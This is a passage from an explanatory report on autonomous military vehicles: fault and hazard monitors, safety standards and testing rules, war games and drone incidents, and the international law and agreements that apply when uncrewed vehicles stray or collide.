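Suppose a damaged lens and featureless scenery are equally likely. The vehicle turns slightly, and several points stay fixed in the image. If this would happen 60 per cent of the time with a damaged lens and 5 per cent of the time with featureless scenery, the probability that the lens is damaged rises from 50 to 92 per cent.

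The turn matters because marks on a lens stay still in the image while the scenery moves. The active form of the method searches for movements that would best distinguish the possible causes and penalizes those that stray too far from the planned path.

Han and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft near an asteroid. Every method, including a simple one with fixed limits, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the active method correctly diagnosed mild faults. In the simulations, the measurements also changed with the viewpoint even when nothing was wrong, so fixed limits can cause false alarms. The researchers did not report how often.

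The method assumes that faults happen one at a time and that each is on the designers' list. A truck in a dust storm could easily have dust on its lens, poor visibility and a moving vehicle ahead at once. It may also have no room for a diagnostic turn if a wall is 10 metres away.

### Alarms for danger ahead

A monitor can also detect dangerous ground instead of faulty perception. In *CUSP*, Kang and Seo (2026) trained an alarm for off-road robots on drives in which a person had taken over before an accident. People usually take over some time after recognising the danger, so three annotators reviewed each video and marked the first moment when continuing would lead into the hazard.

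A network learned to predict that moment from the camera image, the robot's speed and the curve of its path. Twice a second, it produces a score for the risk that driving will turn dangerous within the next four seconds. The software compares the score with normal driving at that site and keeps a running total:

new total = old total + z − 3, or zero if that is negative

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds its normal level. The monitor subtracts 3 from each z value and adds the result to a running total. Successive values of 4, 5, 4 and 6 bring the total from zero to 7, which would trigger an alarm set at 6. An isolated 6 adds only 3, and one normal reading brings the total back to zero. Ignoring brief spikes reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

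Kang and Seo set the alarm's threshold to allow about ten false alarms an hour at each of five new sites. The alarm caught 85 of 142 dangerous events, while the best of nine other methods caught 26. In 64 cases, it sounded more than two seconds before a person took over. Its advantage was largest on sideways slopes and banks, where nothing blocked the path but the robot could tip or slide.

At three of the sites a person steered the robot, and the researchers used the route it later took as its planned path, which is information a real alarm would not have. At the two sites where the robot drove itself, the alarm still detected 44 of 61 events, against 20 for the best other method. However, allowing more false alarms at the other three sites did not raise detection above about 60 per cent. The low camera also could not show a ditch behind a crest until the robot had reached it.

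Ten false alarms an hour were tolerable in this test because dangerous events were very common. Suppose a supply truck meets one hazard every ten hours, and its alarm detects 60 per cent of hazards with the same rate of false alarms. In 100 hours the alarm would give 6 correct warnings and 1,000 false ones. One person supervising twenty such trucks would receive more than three false alarms a minute and would probably start to ignore them.

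Any of these monitors could miss a high-confidence false match between a camera image and a stored map. The image may be sharp, the weather good and the ground ahead safe, even though the vehicle is 10 km from where its software places it.

### What to do after the alarm

An alarm prevents an accident only if the vehicle then does something safer. A self-driving car can usually stop or pull over, although Cruise's taxi dragged a woman while pulling over. A military vehicle may have no clearly safe option. Kang and Seo leave the response to a person or the navigation software.

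A truck on a cleared lane through a minefield should not steer aside. Stopping keeps it off the mines but blocks the vehicles behind, possibly under fire. Reversing along its own tracks is often better, because that ground has already held its weight. But without a rear-facing camera, the truck could soon leave its tracks. If its position estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance travelled, the error after reversing 50 metres is half a metre, roughly the width of a large tyre.

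A boat that stops its engine in a shipping lane can no longer steer out of the way, and a current of half a metre a second will carry it 300 metres in ten minutes. A large ship may need kilometres to stop and may not detect a small, low hull. It is often safer for the boat to slow down, turn on its lights, broadcast a warning and leave the lane by the shortest route, which it can do with a rough heading and without knowing its exact position.

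A drone that may have entered foreign airspace has worse choices. Hovering prolongs any violation, and landing lets the neighbouring country seize the drone, possibly with a warhead on board. The drone can turn back on the opposite compass heading without a position fix, but wind can push it off course. If it flies for ten minutes after its last reliable fix and then ten minutes back, a crosswind of 8 metres a second will put it 9.6 km to one side of where it got that fix.

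Commanders could choose a response for each part of the route before departure. But the vehicle would use its estimated position to decide which response applies, and the fault may be in that estimate. A truck that estimates that it is on an open road when it is in a minefield would follow the plan for the open road. A safer design would give the vehicle a cautious default to use when its position is in doubt, and let a supervisor override that default if the radio link works.

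### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

Tests and monitors mostly deal with failures that someone has thought of. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents nobody foresaw. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways their designers did not expect. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make such a system more dangerous by adding more parts that can interact.

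Paul Scharre applied this argument to autonomous weapons in a 2016 report for CNAS, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A soldier who makes a mistake may realise it and stop, but an autonomous weapon may keep repeating the same mistake until someone regains control. Weapons that use the same software may all fail together. Scharre was writing about targeting, but a fleet of trucks that shares one driving model has the same weakness.

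The 2007 collision between MIT's and Cornell's cars fits Perrow's description well. A map error, a false obstacle and a badly chosen speed threshold for detecting moving objects each seemed minor, and only their combination caused the collision. A monitor could contribute to a similar accident if a false alarm stopped one truck directly in front of another.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, offered a more hopeful view in the 1980s. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have few serious accidents even though their operations are complex and one failure can quickly cause others. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks, open reporting of mistakes and letting junior staff halt an operation. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, created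 after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, is often cited as further evidence for this view. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the programme.

Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate, so its supporters can always say that an accident-free system has not run long enough to have one. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined another organisation with a good record, the American nuclear forces, and found a series of dangerous near misses.

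The hopeful view is harder to apply to self-driving vehicles. On a carrier deck, many of the people who prevent accidents are close enough to spot something odd and shout. A driverless truck lacks the person best placed to do that, the driver. Its support staff can still copy some of the deck crew's methods, for example by recording every takeover and halting the whole fleet when one truck shows a new fault.

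Designers can also loosen the coupling between vehicles by spacing them further apart. A truck travelling at 10 metres a second needs 15 metres to stop on good ground. If it is 15 metres behind a truck that hits a wall, it must brake immediately to avoid a collision, but at 45 metres it can brake up to three seconds later. Wider spacing makes the convoy longer, so it takes more time to pass a dangerous point.

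### What American and British rules require

The main American rule on military autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers weapons and does not apply to unarmed vehicles such as self-driving supply trucks. When the Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its aim of limiting failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as an attack on the wrong target.

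A Department of Defense directive requires hardware and software testing for the weapons it covers, training that explains the system's limits in realistic conditions, and controls that trained operators can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The directive also requires senior officials to review a weapon before development and deployment, unless it is exempt. Further testing is required when a system's operating state changes, including through machine learning. The directive does not set a minimum number of test hours or a maximum failure rate.

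The Pentagon's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers unarmed vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and an official has to accept the risk that remains. Where software alone controls a hazard that could kill, the standard calls for analysis of the design and code as well as thorough safety testing. But reading the code that runs a neural network reveals little about which objects the network will miss. The standard's example of an "improbable" hazard is one with less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring during a vehicle's life. By the 3 / n rule, showing this through driving alone would take three million vehicle lifetimes without a failure.

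The directive is under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

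The 90 days ended on 3 September, but by late November the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the current review to particular weapons, so outsiders may struggle to judge the effect of any change.

Other orders already favour speed. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September that creates a new buying process built around rapid testing and fielding. One task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Its testers may have less freedom to delay a vehicle because the task force is also responsible for getting it into use. Army guidance issued on 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous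 combat vehicles, supply boats and mine-breaching systems by the 2028 financial year.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a separate memorandum on counter-drone systems directs the services to reuse one another's test results and not to repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Reusing results saves time when the system and its surroundings are the same. If the Pentagon extended the rule to self-driving vehicles, officials would have to decide whether a retrained model or a move from desert to forest was a material change that could require a new safety review.

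Britain's Ministry of Defence relies on safety cases, which its standard Def Stan 00-056 describes as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Its separate rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, took effect in 2024 and cover unarmed systems as well as weapons. Neither document sets a required mileage. A team can combine road tests, staged encounters and evidence about monitors, but it should revise the argument if it moves a truck from an English training area to an Estonian forest.

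The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

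## What states do after an accident: war games, past incidents and law

Even a well-tested autonomous vehicle will occasionally hit something or cross a border by mistake. The government that owns it then has to decide whether to admit the error, and the affected government has to decide whether to believe the explanation. No public inquiry has traced a border crossing to machine-learning perception, so the evidence on how states respond comes from war games, surveys and incidents with other causes.

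### War games with drones and autonomous forces

In a war game, people play officials or officers responding to an invented crisis. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports seven games with 28 players who had military experience. Each team of three to five acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams, chosen at random, were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three were told that it was a similar plane and that its crew of four had died.

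All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and the same three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that random assignment gave the crewed plane to exactly those three is one in 35. There are 35 ways to pick three teams from seven, and each was equally likely.

The teams that lost a drone still responded. They worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would invite further attacks, but one officer expressed his team's consensus as "We are not going to war over a Predator." One team moved later flights further from the border, another sent a diplomatic protest and raised the alert level of nearby forces, and a third staged a show of force. The fourth planned to send fighter escorts with future drones, which would put pilots back at risk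 in the next incident.

The games could not show whether players were responding to the crew's death or just to the fact that the aircraft had a crew. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers, using a similar scenario in which the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. On average, the officers chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued.

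In the war game, Katunia deliberately attacked a drone that was where it was allowed to be. When a drone instead strays across a border, the country it enters decides first how to respond. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his war games were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. If drone owners show restraint, other countries may therefore shoot down more of their drones.

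*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes a war game with a less reassuring result. Players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and chose how much those systems could do alone. Some used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

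The two results are compatible. Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to talk before anyone fired, while in RAND's game the machines' speed contributed to the escalation. A stray supply truck leaves people time to think, but two groups of armed boats that react to each other within seconds may not. A commander who sets the boats to full autonomy to show resolve also removes the person who could stop them after a collision. RAND calls its work exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such escalation would happen.

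*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game that included an accident caused by an AI weapon. In the game, 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first round, each team set rules for using the new weapon after reading that its accuracy was high or low and its crew well or poorly trained. In the second round, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia, and China then either escalated or tried to keep things as they were. China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect.

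If the teams were split evenly, each comparison had about 24 teams on each side. With so few teams, a comparison could easily fail to detect a difference between half of one side choosing an option and three quarters of the other side choosing it. The teams also played only the country whose weapon had misfired, so the game does not show whether Chinese officials would have believed the misfire was an accident.

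Players in all these games knew that nobody would die, and they faced no voters or television pictures of a dead crew. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes may make players accept more risk than they would in a real crisis. He also recruited people with military experience, although elected politicians usually make the final decision. War games can show that a response is plausible and what reasons people give for it, but not how likely a war is.

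### Whether people excuse a machine's error

Survey experiments reach many more people, but most study how people assign blame within one side. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave participants descriptions of fatal accidents in cars that a person and a machine drove together. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, the machine's share of the blame fell. If a military vehicle had an accident like the one in Tempe, where the software misjudged a pedestrian and the operator was looking down, the public might therefore focus its blame on the supervising soldier.

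More recent work extends this to more independent machines. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied how 628 participants divided blame when a person and a machine acted independently and both contributed to harm. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied how much a military system did on its own and asked Americans how much they blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. A government whose airspace a drone has entered must instead decide whether to excuse the state that sent it, whichever part of the system went wrong.

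Other surveys measure support for autonomous weapons before any accident has happened. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large American sample, attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed that the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries reacted in similar ways to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. An army that could show a low error rate might win more support at home, but these findings are little evidence of how a rival would react to one of its errors.

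Polish opinion after the Russian drone incursion of September 2025 is more relevant, because the drones and the danger were real. Donald Trump suggested that the incursion could have been a mistake. In a poll published a week after the incursion, 81.7 per cent of Poles rejected the possibility of an accident and 10.6 per cent accepted it, according to the Kyiv Independent's *82% of Poles reject Trump's claim Russian drone incursion was accidental* (2025). CBOS, a Polish polling institute, found that two thirds saw the incursion as the first step in a new phase of Russian aggression, while 16 per cent thought it had little significance.

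The polls show that few people believe a claim of accident when it concerns a country already at war next door. They do not show that people mistake accidents for attacks, since the cause is still in dispute and these respondents may well have been right. Baltic governments reacted very differently to stray Ukrainian drones in 2026, and mostly blamed Russian jamming.

### Shoot-downs, collisions and strays

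Lin-Greenberg begins with two real incidents that resemble his experiment. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Both incidents involved the same countries and border, but the jet was more valuable than the drone, and one of its two crew members died. It was also Russia's second such loss in two months, which may have made Russia less willing to ignore it.

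On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone that cost about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) points out that tensions were already high because the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran, and argues that the absence of a crew kept the incident from starting a wider war.

The two governments disagreed about where the drone was. American officials said it was 34 km from the Iranian coast, about 12 km outside the limit of Iran's airspace. Iran published coordinates inside the limit and displayed wreckage that it said came from its waters. The drone could cover 12 km in little more than a minute at its cruising speed of roughly 570 km/h. Both governments released maps, but neither released complete flight data that outsiders could check.

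Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". The United States instead carried out a cyber attack that damaged Iran's ability to target oil tankers. An Iranian commander said his forces had also tracked a crewed American patrol aircraft nearby and had chosen not to fire at it. If so, both governments treated an attack on a drone as less serious than an attack on a crewed aircraft.

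This case gives only limited support to the idea of restraint, because the strikes nearly went ahead and another president might not have stopped them. The United States also never conceded that the drone had strayed, so the incident does not show how Iran would have treated an admitted error.

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. According to the United States, they dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it, and one then struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. The Pentagon released video from the drone that showed a fighter approaching while dumping fuel and, afterwards, a bent propeller blade. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control in a sharp turn after entering an area Russia had closed for its war.

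American officials called the interception reckless, but thought the pilot had probably not meant to hit the drone. The two defence ministers spoke by phone the next day. The United States did not retaliate and soon resumed its flights, reportedly further from Crimea. Perception software played no part in the crash. Video from the drone's camera was important evidence afterwards, and a vehicle that had lost its data link could not have supplied it.

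In two other cases, an uncrewed object crossed a border, apparently by mistake. On 9 March 2022 India fired a missile into Pakistan, where it flew more than 100 km and crashed without hurting anyone. India admitted the launch two days later, called it an accident and eventually dismissed three officers. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry but did not retaliate. The missile carried no warhead, and Pakistan could see where it had landed before having to decide how to respond, so the incident tested its restraint less than a hit on a barracks would have.

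The second was the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. China said it was a civilian research airship that strong winds had blown off course. The United States called it a surveillance balloon, postponed the secretary of state's visit to Beijing, and shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. China refused a call from the American defence secretary the same day. The Pentagon later said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the country, which would fit a surveillance craft that had drifted off course. The crossing damaged relations for months, although the balloon carried no crew and nobody was hurt.

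None of these incidents led to a war, but they are weak evidence that such accidents generally don't. They are few and well known, governments may keep quieter cases secret, and the states involved had strong reasons to avoid fighting each other.

### Easier restraint, greater suspicion

One view is that uncrewed vehicles make crises safer. *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University's Pardee School, summarises Lin-Greenberg's later argument that leaders face less pressure to retaliate when they lose a machine. He adds that leaders are also tempted to start more confrontations, although generally less intense ones, because they have less to lose. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), a proposal by a retired American submarine officer, suggests that drones could even be useful in a crisis, because each side could damage the other's machines without killing anyone.

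The effect on the total risk depends on two numbers:

expected crises = number of incidents × chance that each becomes a crisis

Suppose crewed patrols lead to 10 dangerous incidents a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a crisis. That is one crisis every five years on average. If uncrewed patrols lead to 50 incidents a year, each with a 0.2 per cent chance, there is one crisis every ten years. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, there is one every four years. War games give some reason to think that an incident is less likely to become a crisis when the patrol is uncrewed, but they don't establish how much less likely.

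The opposing view is that nobody can tell an error from a deliberate probe. A paper on The Forge, an Australian military education website, argues that autonomous systems are more likely to cause unintended escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the related fear of "flash wars", in which weapons react to one another faster than people can intervene.

A crew that has strayed into a neighbour's territory can answer the radio, follow an escort or surrender, as the American sailors did at Farsi Island. A silent uncrewed aircraft could be lost, or its owner could be using it to test how long the neighbour's radar takes to find it. Its track may not show which. If half of all stray drones and half of all probes turn back after a few minutes, seeing a drone turn back gives the neighbour no reason to change what it already believed about the owner.

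Shugart gives two reasons why suspicion could be especially dangerous between the United States and China. The two countries disagree about which waters and airspace are international, so they may disagree about who was in the wrong place. In a naval war fought with missiles, the side that lands the first effective attack has a large advantage, which gives both countries a reason to act before they know what happened.

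The argument about restraint concerns how the owner reacts to losing a machine, while the argument about suspicion concerns how the neighbour reacts to finding one. Poland's response in 2025 shows that suspicion does not always lead to force. The German broadcaster DW reported that most Poles rejected the idea of an accident and that European leaders strongly condemned the incursion. Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and the alliance sent more air defences to its eastern border, according to the Dutch research institute Clingendael (2025). These steps put forces on the border at higher readiness without an attack on Russia, though more alert forces might fire sooner at the next machine that strays across.

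### The rules at sea and in the air

The international collision regulations apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other suitable means. Lawyers disagree about whether cameras and microphones can meet this requirement when no person is watching or listening. Even if they can, the look-out must be good enough for the conditions. The winning software in the boat contest described earlier found 70 per cent of moving obstacles, which would be hard to defend as a proper look-out in a busy harbour.

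Ships of all states have a right of innocent passage through another state's territorial sea. They must keep moving and must not threaten the coastal state or gather information about its defences. An uncrewed boat that enters by mistake and circles while determining its position would probably not qualify, although the law allows a ship to stop because of distress or an emergency beyond its control. Submarines and other underwater vehicles must travel on the surface and show their flag, so the right does not cover an underwater drone that enters by mistake while submerged.

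Foreign courts and police have no power over a warship, even after a collision. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. A boat with nobody aboard fits this definition poorly. The United States argues that its uncrewed vessels still have immunity because they are government ships on non-commercial service. It protested on that ground when China seized its underwater glider in 2016. Immunity protects the vessel from seizure, but it does not remove the owner's duty to pay for damage. The coastal state can order a warship that ignores its laws to leave, but an autonomous boat may be unable to receive the order.

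Aircraft have no right of innocent passage over another country, and the Chicago Convention of 1944 forbids military aircraft from flying there without that country's consent. The drone that mistook one lake for another therefore broke this rule as soon as it crossed the border. The convention's ban on shooting at aircraft in flight protects only civil aircraft. Many lawyers hold that a state should still warn or intercept a military intruder before using force, but this is largely to protect the crew, so the case for restraint is weaker when the aircraft has no crew. Military vehicles also need a country's consent to enter by land.

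### Who answers for a machine's mistake

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and legally a military drone is part of those forces. The state cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the software decided. It is harder to determine whether an unintended act breaks the law. Most of the legal debate concerns machines that use force by mistake, such as an autonomous submarine that misreads two passing warships as attackers and sinks them.

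Under a strict-liability standard, the owner has broken the law because no attack was under way, even if it built and tested the submarine carefully. The other standard excuses an honest and "objectively reasonable" mistake, judged by the information available at the time. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts this excuse, but only for defensive reactions made on the spot.

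Most of the decisions that matter in a machine's accident are made long before it happens. A reasonable state would train the system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and review whether its use would be lawful. After a failure, the state would withdraw the system and test it again. It would also have to prove that it had done all this, so its test records would become evidence. A proposed higher standard, "abundance of caution", would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against another autonomous system. Governments have not agreed that the law requires these extra measures.

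A state can also plead force majeure when an event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. It loses this defence if its own conduct contributed to the event or if it had accepted the risk. Suppose one country's underwater drones use sonar to examine another's, which respond by jamming. The first group treats the jamming as hostile and fires warning shots, and the second replies with missiles, though neither government wanted a fight. Both states might have pleaded force majeure when such vehicles were rare, but with many more of them at sea, each should have foreseen the encounter and tested for it.

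Only parts of this analysis reach an unarmed vehicle that strays.

| Legal question | Armed vehicle fires by mistake | Unarmed vehicle strays |
|---|---|---|
| Has the owner used force? | Yes | Usually not |
| Do careful design and testing excuse the owner? | Perhaps, if the mistake was objectively reasonable | Probably not, since entry without consent is itself the breach |
| Can the owner plead force majeure? | Only for an unforeseeable event outside its control | The same, and known jamming weakens the plea |
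| Does the owner owe compensation for damage? | Yes, if it broke the law, and possibly even if not | The same |

When a vehicle strays across a border, the "objectively reasonable" standard matters mainly to the neighbouring state. Shooting down a drone over its own territory is border enforcement, but bombing the base that launched it is a use of force in another country and requires a reasonable belief that the neighbour is under attack. One unarmed drone 2 km inside the border would rarely justify that belief. The drone's owner can make a mistaken response less likely by calling the neighbour at once and sharing the vehicle's logs, though the logs may reveal secret capabilities.

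If a third country sends false satellite signals, it may itself have broken the law, and the drone's owner has a better case for force majeure. That case is weaker if the owner knew of the interference and still planned a route through the affected area, close to the border. By the same reasoning, an army accepts the risk if it sends a camera-guided drone over fresh snow after its own tests have shown that snow causes false matches.

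States are already strictly liable for damage that their space objects do on the ground, meaning they must pay even if they were not at fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after one of its nuclear-powered satellites broke up over Canadian territory in 1978. A 1952 treaty has a similar rule for foreign aircraft but exempts military ones. Extending such a rule to stray military drones would spare victims having to show why a neural network failed. Governments that operate many drones would have to accept the cost, and paying for the damage would not settle whether a drone had been spying.

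### Agreements, markings and hotlines

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of collisions and near misses between their navies. It required both sides to keep their ships clear of each other and to give notice of dangerous activities at sea, normally three to five days ahead. It also banned simulated attacks and set common signals. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss incidents. Many naval historians credit the agreement with making encounters safer, but relations between the two countries were also improving when they signed it, so its own effect is hard to judge.

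Shugart argues that the Russian pilots' actions over the Black Sea in 2023 would have violated this agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed. He finds similar gaps in newer texts. A 2014 memorandum between the United States and China appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It includes guidance for commanders against shining lasers at people, but none on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. A 2015 supplement on air encounters is ambiguous about how uncrewed aircraft should avoid each other. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which many Pacific navies use, also leaves out uncrewed vessels and provides no way to communicate with them.

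He proposes three ways to close the gaps. The United States could declare, alone or with allies, that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. It could negotiate small changes to the texts with China. Or it could seek a broader agreement that bans nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, sets areas where these vehicles must be unarmed, and requires each side to report any that have "gone rogue". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a separate Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 one, as a forum where states could share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning.

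A state can report a rogue vehicle only if it has noticed the fault. A drone that calculates a wrong position with high confidence looks normal to its operators, and a boat that fails to detect a fishing vessel gives no warning before a collision. Ships out of control already show two red lights, one above the other, but the boat's software would have to recognise the fault before switching them on. In such cases the neighbouring state is likely to notice first, so a useful hotline has to let that state ask whether a vehicle is lost before shooting at it.

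Hotlines also help only if both sides are willing to use them during a crisis, when they are most needed. The American and Russian ministers spoke within a day of the 2023 collision, but China declined to talk about the balloon. Shugart writes that Chinese officials tend to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, and that they see some benefit in making American patrols feel risky.

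Markings would help a coastguard or fighter pilot to identify a vehicle's owner. In wartime, though, bright markings would make the vehicle easier for the enemy to see. Paint is also easy to fake or change, and the Zagreb drone had a red star under the Ukrainian colours. A radio identity signal works at longer range and in the dark, but it reveals the vehicle's position. Markings and radio signals would both be easier to accept in peacetime patrols and trials than in combat.

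Announcing test areas is the easiest remedy, because states already warn ships and aircraft about missile tests and gunnery practice. A warning keeps fishing boats away, and a neighbouring state that finds a drone nearby will know it may have escaped from a trial. But foreign intelligence services also learn where to look, and a government could announce a test as cover for deliberately sending a vehicle across a border.

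Shugart expects limited results from such agreements. They are rare, and negotiating one can use up trust instead of building it. He recommends rules about visible behaviour, such as keeping a certain distance, because neither side can easily verify promises about the other's software. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly fighting on their border in 2020, although they may have limited the number of deaths. In a full crisis, states may want the freedom to harass each other's drones because nobody is aboard.

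By late November 2026, governments had adopted few measures specifically for accidents with uncrewed vehicles. Sixty countries had endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sets out shared principles. It is not legally binding and contains no procedure for handling a collision or a stray vehicle. The parties to the 2014 and 2015 US–China memoranda and the Pacific code do not appear to have published amendments covering uncrewed craft, and the Autonomous Incidents Agreement was still a proposal. The International Maritime Organization has been working on a code for autonomous cargo ships and plans to make it binding in the 2030s, but the code will not cover warships.
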